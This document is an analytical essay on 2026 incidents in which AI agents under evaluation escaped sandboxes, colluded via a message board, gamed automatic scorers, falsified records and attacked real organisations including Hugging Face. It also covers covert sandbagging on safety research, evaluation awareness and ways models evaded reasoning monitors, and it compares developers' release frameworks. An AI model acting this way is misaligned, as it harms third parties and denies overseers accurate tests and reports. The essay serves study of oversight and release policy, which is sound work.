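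The two readings are compatible. The old test results were a poor guide to the new model, but the routine of limiting access to it, monitoring it and pausing worked. All of this happened inside the company, so the episode supports careful internal deployment much more than public release.

### Tests that reached real systems

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators linked a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to OpenAI's own models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing how well several models could exploit security flaws, and had reduced their safeguards to learn what they were capable of. AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

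Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get past.

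An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, so a stricter policy on public release would not have prevented it.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment left them connected. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an incident in which agents under test acted against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*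 (2026) calls the incident "one of several across the sector".

Anthropic changed its explanation within about six weeks. In July it considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It noted that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised its target was real. Anthropic wrote that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but that it wanted more tests before drawing that conclusion.

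In September, after a longer investigation that uncovered a fourth incident, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) put more of the blame on the models. They had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers repeatedly re-ran the newest model from around the point where it had stopped, it usually continued the attack. Its good behaviour in July may therefore have been luck, and a developer can easily draw the wrong lesson from a single incident like this.

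The models had also gone wrong for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. When researchers replayed parts of its run with added evidence that the company was real, it acted against the company in 67 per cent of replays, compared with 69 per cent without that evidence. A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23 per cent, nearly all of which involved only reading, and an explicit message from the operator reduced it to zero. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and evidence that it was not did not meaningfully change its behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. A clear statement of what was out of bounds would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, but a developer could not have inferred from this that it would stop Mythos 5.

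### Whether anyone could have known earlier

OpenAI could have known about much of the problem in May. According to its timeline, the agents exchanged their first unauthorised message on 12 May, during training, and first gained unintended internet access two weeks later. An internal team had noticed both kinds of activity by late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted its tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. The company now says some early signs should have prompted a faster response.

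OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The independent account does not settle how OpenAI missed the signs in May, because the company asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

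Others had seen parts of the pattern. METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In July, UK AISI described a test that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems.

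Impossible tasks recur in these cases. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and those 198 included 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic's fourth incident, in January, began when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It then broke into an unrelated organisation's machine, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run. Anthropic did not find this case until August. If it had read the records in January, it would have had half a year's warning that a model with no honest way to finish or stop may turn to systems outside the test.

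The size of the Hugging Face attack was harder to foresee. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected a few agents to have escaped separately. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known cheat involved a single agent that altered the tests it had to pass or looked up the answers. In this attack, hundreds of agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. They also tried to falsify records of their actions, though only to deceive the automatic scorer. Cotra worries that future agents will also hide their actions from people, so the next warning may be less clear.

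Anthropic likewise says that its incidents were more severe cases of faults it had already described, not a new kind of misalignment. Developers knew that models cheat and take reckless shortcuts, but not how much damage these tendencies could do in more persistent models that could work together.

In the September interview, Stratechery pressed Greg Brockman on why OpenAI had not used a model with strong hacking skills to check its own sandbox. OpenAI had been preparing for such models since at least February. Brockman replied that a couple of months earlier the models would have been much less capable and would have made much less progress. He added that some of OpenAI's best engineers had built a more secure sandbox after the company began thinking about the problem early in the year. His reply reasonably explains why OpenAI might miss obscure flaws that only a strong model could find,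 but OpenAI did not need a stronger model to pass on the warning from May or switch on its monitors.

### What carries over in training

Models that learn to cheat in training can also misbehave in other, more serious ways. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on making biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face case, it carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight production models that Anthropic tested did so.

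Even harmless training can lead to unwanted behavior on other tasks. OpenAI sometimes trains agents to work together on one task. It believes this led them to collaborate on separate tasks, where it had not allowed them to communicate.

Good behaviour can also carry over to situations unlike those in training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Although advising somebody else is quite different from facing the choice oneself, the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. When the team trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score on that test improved but its results in separate audits did not. So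 a developer can teach a model to pass a test without changing much else about it, and cannot tell from the score alone whether this has happened.

Anthropic found something similar when it studied Mythos 5. In some of the company's training environments, the task is impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. Researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from partway through its training and trained it further on a wider range of these environments. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the partway version averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1, and the version with the extra training 2.8. The test scenarios were not part of the training.

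Anthropic had left such environments out of the released model. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early ones and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range seen between otherwise similar runs. Staff found that version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the environments made models lazy. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. The environments probably worked, but its tests were not sensitive enough to show how much harm leaving them out would do.

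Anthropic's later comparison of its models, listed here roughly from oldest to newest, may show the effect. One test was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. The other was a set of tasks that a model could complete only by trying to leave its sandbox.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
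| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox became less common over time, except with Mythos 5. The hacking exercise shows no such trend. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on one test and worse on the other. Somebody who had tested only the Opus models would not have expected a rate near 82 per cent from Mythos 5. Anthropic warns against reading the exact rates too literally, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

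Jack Lindsey wrote in December, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over much better than others. But developers cannot yet predict which kinds will.

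A new fault can also appear in a model whose predecessor hardly had it. Brockman told Stratechery in September that GPT-6 Astra was "our most aligned model yet". *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November, reported that Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched programming tasks, Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when it presented the work as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so testing Sol would have given no warning.

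The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved things like teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. If the doubts did cause the poor work, improving a model's ethical judgement could give it new reasons to quietly hold back effort. That would complicate OpenAI's plan to use AI to help align stronger AI, especially since its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

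### Models that suspect a test

Safety tests are becoming harder to trust, even when developers repeat them for every new model. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will be better than its conduct in ordinary use.

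Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. If every test is informative, the highest rate of misbehaviour still compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the $p$ that satisfies

$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05$$

which is about 0.3 per cent. Now suppose that the model suspected a test in 960 of the 1,000, and that its behaviour in those says nothing about what it does otherwise. Only 40 informative tests remain. Replacing 1,000 with 40 gives a limit of about 7 per cent, more than 20 times as high. This is close to the worst case, because a model can suspect a test and behave exactly as it would anyway.

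Developers cannot just discard the tests in which a model says it suspects it is being tested, because it may recognise other tests without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI's testing of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 per cent and 11 per cent. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing such awareness.

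A model's internal activity can also reflect the difference between tests and real use when its output does not mention it. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that a simple statistical classifier could tell test prompts from real-use prompts using the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. This does not show that the model acts on the difference.

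It is hard to tell whether a safety lesson has worked when models can recognise that they are being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that covert actions fell about 30-fold but that some serious failures remained. The models often recognised that their alignment was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

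Anthropic's incidents show that models can also behave worse when they believe they are in a simulation. Mythos 5 did so when it treated the real internet as a simulation in which harm did not count. In the later hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Their rates of 31 and 33 per cent may therefore overstate how often they would take such actions in a setting they believed was real. Anthropic suspects that models learn to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. Developers want a model to behave the same whatever it believes about its surroundings, but test scores do not show that it does.

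### Which lessons have lasted

Practical rules for handling models have carried over best, both from one model to the next and between organisations. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and to confirm that each task is solvable. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may be false ("You do not have internet access"). UK AISI separately tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests before resuming most of them in October. These precautions make sense for almost any capable agent, whatever its particular faults.

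Lessons about the general kinds of failure have also held from one model to the next. Cheating, recklessness and trouble with impossible tasks appeared in several models from different companies, so a developer should expect them in the next one. OpenAI has expanded its training to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken, and is teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, objects that the company regards the problem as "mostly prosaic". OpenAI does concede that future incidents may not resemble this one.

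Estimates of how often a model will misbehave, and explanations of why, have carried over poorly from one model to the next. Opus 4.7's results did not predict Mythos 5's, and Sol's did not predict Astra's. Developers have to repeat the measurements for each model, and sometimes for a new use of the same model.

Monitoring is worth keeping from one model to the next, but a particular monitor may stop working when the model changes. Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the records of its first three incidents. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions too. But when they hid the internal research model's reasoning, the monitor no longer flagged anything.

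Future models may also be harder to monitor in general. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) uses UK AISI's tests of models before release to track the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent. Many of those properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

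## How developers decide whom to give a new model and when

Test results for one model are a poor guide to the next, so developers need rules for acting on each new set of results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published such rules. The rules have much the same structure even though people at these companies disagree about the path to AGI, which suggests that their views on the path don't determine how cautious the rules are. The rules differ mainly over who decides, what staff may do with an unreleased model, and how much competitors matter.

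The documents are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework, but in September OpenAI still applied the existing version's thresholds to GPT-6 Astra.

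| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| What triggers extra precautions | Ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, commit sabotage, or automate research | Ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, stealth, or AI research |
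| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by a safety group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Use inside the company | Safeguards during development at the highest level | Published risk analysis for the riskiest internal models | Review before high-risk internal use, for some risks only |

### Abilities as triggers

OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well. A model is Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

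Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon that might cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could help develop a new weapon.

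Developers can apply these rules without deciding how close AGI is, whether the recipe for it is complete, or why the model works. Brockman and Sutskever could test the same model and agree that it had crossed a threshold. The thresholds for automated AI research come closest to depending on a view about AGI, since Anthropic wants its version to catch the start of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the speed of progress would make it grow 81-fold, as much as it normally grows in two years.

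It is hard to tell when a company has reached such a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In July, the company revised the definition, saying it had "proven difficult to operationalize". METR's October estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ranges from well below a doubling to well above it, and Anthropic measures from a different baseline.

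Difficulties with forecasting also led Anthropic to loosen its rules. Its first policy, from 2023, called for tests to give warning while models were still about a sixfold increase in effective compute short of a dangerous level, which is about nine months at the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. In 2026 it also stopped listing the specific controls that future models would need, and it now looks for a strong argument that the risk is under control. The looser rules may be more honest than keeping a number nobody could justify, but they leave more to the judgement of whoever applies them.

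Google DeepMind still uses a kind of buffer. It sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so that a model should trigger an alarm before it can reach a critical level between two full assessments. But one critical level can only be recognised afterwards, because a model reaches that level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster as a result.

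### Who applies the rules

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, then tells the company's leaders whether it thinks the model is safe enough to deploy. The leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

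At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. At least 200 employees see the full risk report, which makes it harder to hide a bad argument. The company must get an outside review whenever the Trust asks for one. It must also get one if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out information readers need to judge the risk.

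Google DeepMind does not say what its "appropriate governance function" is. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

All three companies therefore judge their own models, by standards that leave them a lot of discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critical commentary, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI never specifies how sure it must be that its safeguards work. A company could claim to have followed it whether it required 90 per cent or 99.9 per cent confidence.

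### Models that only staff can use

Rules that apply only to public release would not have covered the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Google DeepMind's rules on misuse require the company to judge its safeguards adequate before it gives outsiders a model with dangerous hacking skills, but not before its own staff use the model. The company argues that background checks and access restrictions deal well enough with employees who might misuse the model. Those measures do not address a model that attacks somebody on its own initiative. For that danger, Google DeepMind separately reviews high-risk internal uses of models that are good at stealth or AI research, though it does not require this review for further development.

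Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has already analysed. This rule applies at least to models that do large-scale research fully autonomously. Outsiders now learn more than they did before the rule, but staff may have used the model for weeks before the analysis comes out.

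OpenAI's written rule is the strictest because it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. OpenAI first had to apply it in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August, gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards, the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI had paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the attack. It delayed a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra until 28 August while it made the training environment more secure. It also began to block internal use of such models until they had passed an alignment evaluation.

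In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different protections for three stages. The company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when the public uses them. Staged protections address what went wrong in the summer better than a single decision on release day would.

### How competitors affect the rules

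Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The company changed that promise in February 2026. It reasoned that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

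Anthropic now promises to delay models that cross the automated-research threshold in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model's risks are contained, and Anthropic must then match their precautions. Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and careless, which seems the most likely situation given how close Amodei says the leading companies are. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not committed to doing so.

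OpenAI made a similar exception earlier. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, though it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. Google DeepMind also considers whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public, because its own release would then add less danger.

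That reasoning is sound for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if criminals can use an equally capable one. But if every company compares its model only with what the others have released, each release can look harmless while the total risk rises, and the least careful company sets the standard. Anthropic partly guards against this. It must report when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, and the board and the Trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

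Provisions that let a company relax its release requirements when a competitor releases a model probably explain more about how companies release models than their views on AGI do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have such provisions, although OpenAI's leaders trust the known recipe for AGI and Google DeepMind's leaders don't rely on it alone.

### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022 and released it in March 2023. None of the three companies had published a framework by then. Anthropic was the first of them to publish one, in September 2023.

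OpenAI launched ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5 while GPT-4 was still unreleased. Brockman told Stratechery that he had expected GPT-4 to be the model that changed the world, and that OpenAI launched ChatGPT first so that its servers and software would be ready. By his account, then, the order was partly an engineering decision. It is consistent with OpenAI's case for gradual release, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI chose it for safety reasons.

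The delay shows that a company can hold back a finished model for half a year and still succeed with it. But OpenAI had fewer close competitors in 2022, so the same delay would hurt it more now.

### Mythos and the defenders

By 2026 the main reason for limiting access was the risk of hacking. In February OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme to give vetted security workers fuller use of its models. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, its model capable of hacking. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for hacking, so such restrictions depend on the company's judgement.

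Brockman criticised this approach in the Stratechery interview. He described an instinct to "restrict access massively" when models become good at hacking, and said the result was "time that defenders lost". He expects attackers to get the same capabilities eventually. OpenAI calls the time until then the Defender's Window, when people protecting computer systems can have the best models and most attackers can't. He thinks defenders need all of that time, because an attacker can use a new tool immediately while a defender has to persuade executives, find staff and keep the business running. OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work and used Astra to search its own systems for flaws.

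Brockman's point is strongest for defenders whom nobody has selected for early access, such as a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software. But a restricted release still gives the selected defenders a head start, which they would lose if everybody got access at once. The debate should therefore focus on how quickly a company can vet people. Brockman also said that models from a couple of months earlier would have achieved much less, which suggests that defenders without access lost less than his complaint implies. OpenAI also has a financial interest in wider access.

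### Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model. It released the model broadly two days later.

The evidence of danger was strong. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Since the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file.

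OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking skills to a small group of testers, and planned to follow this with a wider programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version trained to refuse such work. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the company's test attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The improvement is large, but an attacker can try again. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, there would be a 59 per cent chance that at least one worked. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses filters outside the model and watches for suspicious accounts. An attacker would have to get past all of these safeguards while repeatedly triggering refusals.

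Other protections deal with what Astra might do without a malicious user. One test was based on the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs without its production safeguards, while Astra never tried. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever customers let it use tools. Constantin puts the overhead of this new monitoring at about 20 per cent of compute. If the monitor flags a problem, a ChatGPT user may have to approve the next step, while an API task stops.

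However, OpenAI was relying more on monitoring, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks.

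A Critical rating therefore led OpenAI to delay the release by a few weeks and give users different levels of access. The company never had to conclude that the model was too dangerous to release. Whether this was cautious enough depends on the safeguards, which OpenAI assessed itself.

### What a developer can take back

OpenAI can still change who has access to Astra because it runs the model on servers it controls. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, sorts releases into six levels of access.

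1. Fully closed: only the developer, or even just part of it, can use the system.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer widens access over a set period.
3. Hosted: people use the system through an interface such as a chat page.
4. Cloud or API: people can build on the system and sometimes train it further, but it stays on servers where the developer can track its use.
5. Downloadable: people can run the model themselves, although the developer may withhold other parts, such as the training data.
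6. Fully open: everything is available, including the data.

As release becomes more open, outsiders can study a system more thoroughly and power is less concentrated in a few companies. The developer also loses control, mostly between the fourth and fifth levels, where the weights leave its servers.

A developer can try to restrict who downloads a model, but Solaiman considers this unreliable because researchers may pass the weights on to colleagues. The restriction does make copying less convenient. A very large model also needs expensive hardware, which keeps some people from running it, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

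A model can also become more widely available than its developer intended. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after its hosted release, before Stability AI had chosen to release them. The company could no longer withdraw the model. A developer can therefore count on being able to withdraw a model only if it keeps the weights secure. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include protection against the theft of weights in their frameworks.

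The Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it needed a safeguard that would remain in downloaded copies. It removed cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement, perhaps because hacking and ordinary programming require many of the same skills.

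Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Restoring knowledge that a model lacks is harder than switching off a filter, but somebody with the weights can train the model on the missing material. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models. If open-weight models lag by a similar amount in hacking skills, a company that spends two months vetting defenders uses up most of the Defender's Window.

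### What a limited trial is worth

An example shows when it helps to release a model to a few people first. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a serious flaw remains after testing, and that such a flaw would cause harm $H$ if everyone got the model. Releasing to everyone at once then has an expected harm of $0.05H$.

Now suppose that the developer first gives the model to 1 per cent of users, that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, and that the trial has a chance $d$ of revealing the flaw if there is one. If the trial reveals it, the developer fixes it and only the trial users' 1 per cent of the harm occurs. Otherwise the whole harm occurs. The expected harm is

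$$0.05\,\bigl[d\times0.01H+(1-d)\times H\bigr]$$

With $d=0.8$ this is $0.0104H$, about a fifth of the harm from releasing to everyone at once. Nearly all of the remaining harm comes from cases where the trial misses the flaw.

| Chance that the trial reveals the flaw | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0500H |
| 20% | 0.0401H |
| 50% | 0.0253H |
| 80% | 0.0104H |
| 95% | 0.0030H |
| 100% | 0.0005H |

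Cutting the trial from 1 per cent of users to 0.1 per cent reduces the expected harm only from $0.0104H$ to about $0.0100H$, even if the chance of finding the flaw, $d$, stays at 80 per cent. A smaller trial would probably be less likely to find the flaw, so it could easily increase the expected harm. The developer gains much more by monitoring the trial users more closely. For flaws that people hide, or that take a year to show, $d$ may be close to zero however many people take part.

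The example changes if one use can cause the whole harm, as with a model that helps somebody start an epidemic. If that use happens during the trial, the expected harm is still $0.05H$, so the trial hasn't reduced it. The value of a trial then depends on who takes part. Vetted biologists are less likely than the general public to make a weapon, but they are also less likely to try the things that would expose the flaw. A developer would also need testers to attack the model under supervision before anyone else has access.

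A longer trial also delays the model's benefits for most users. Let $H$ be \$10 billion, and suppose that each week of the trial has a one-in-three chance of revealing a flaw that earlier weeks missed. The first week then prevents about \$165 million of expected harm, the second \$110 million, the third \$73 million and the fourth \$49 million. If each week of delay costs the public \$50 million in lost benefits, the developer should run the trial for three weeks. If it costs \$20 million, the trial should last six weeks.

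Brockman is in effect objecting that the weekly cost is much higher when those waiting include defenders whom attackers will soon be able to reach. If it were more than \$165 million, even one week's wait would cost more than it saved. But a developer can lower that cost without ending the trial by admitting more defenders, roughly as OpenAI planned to do for Astra's advanced skills.

With open weights, the developer has to find the flaw before publishing them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were published 12 days after the model's release. At the invented rate of a one-in-three chance per week, a developer running a trial of that length would have only about an even chance of finding the flaw.
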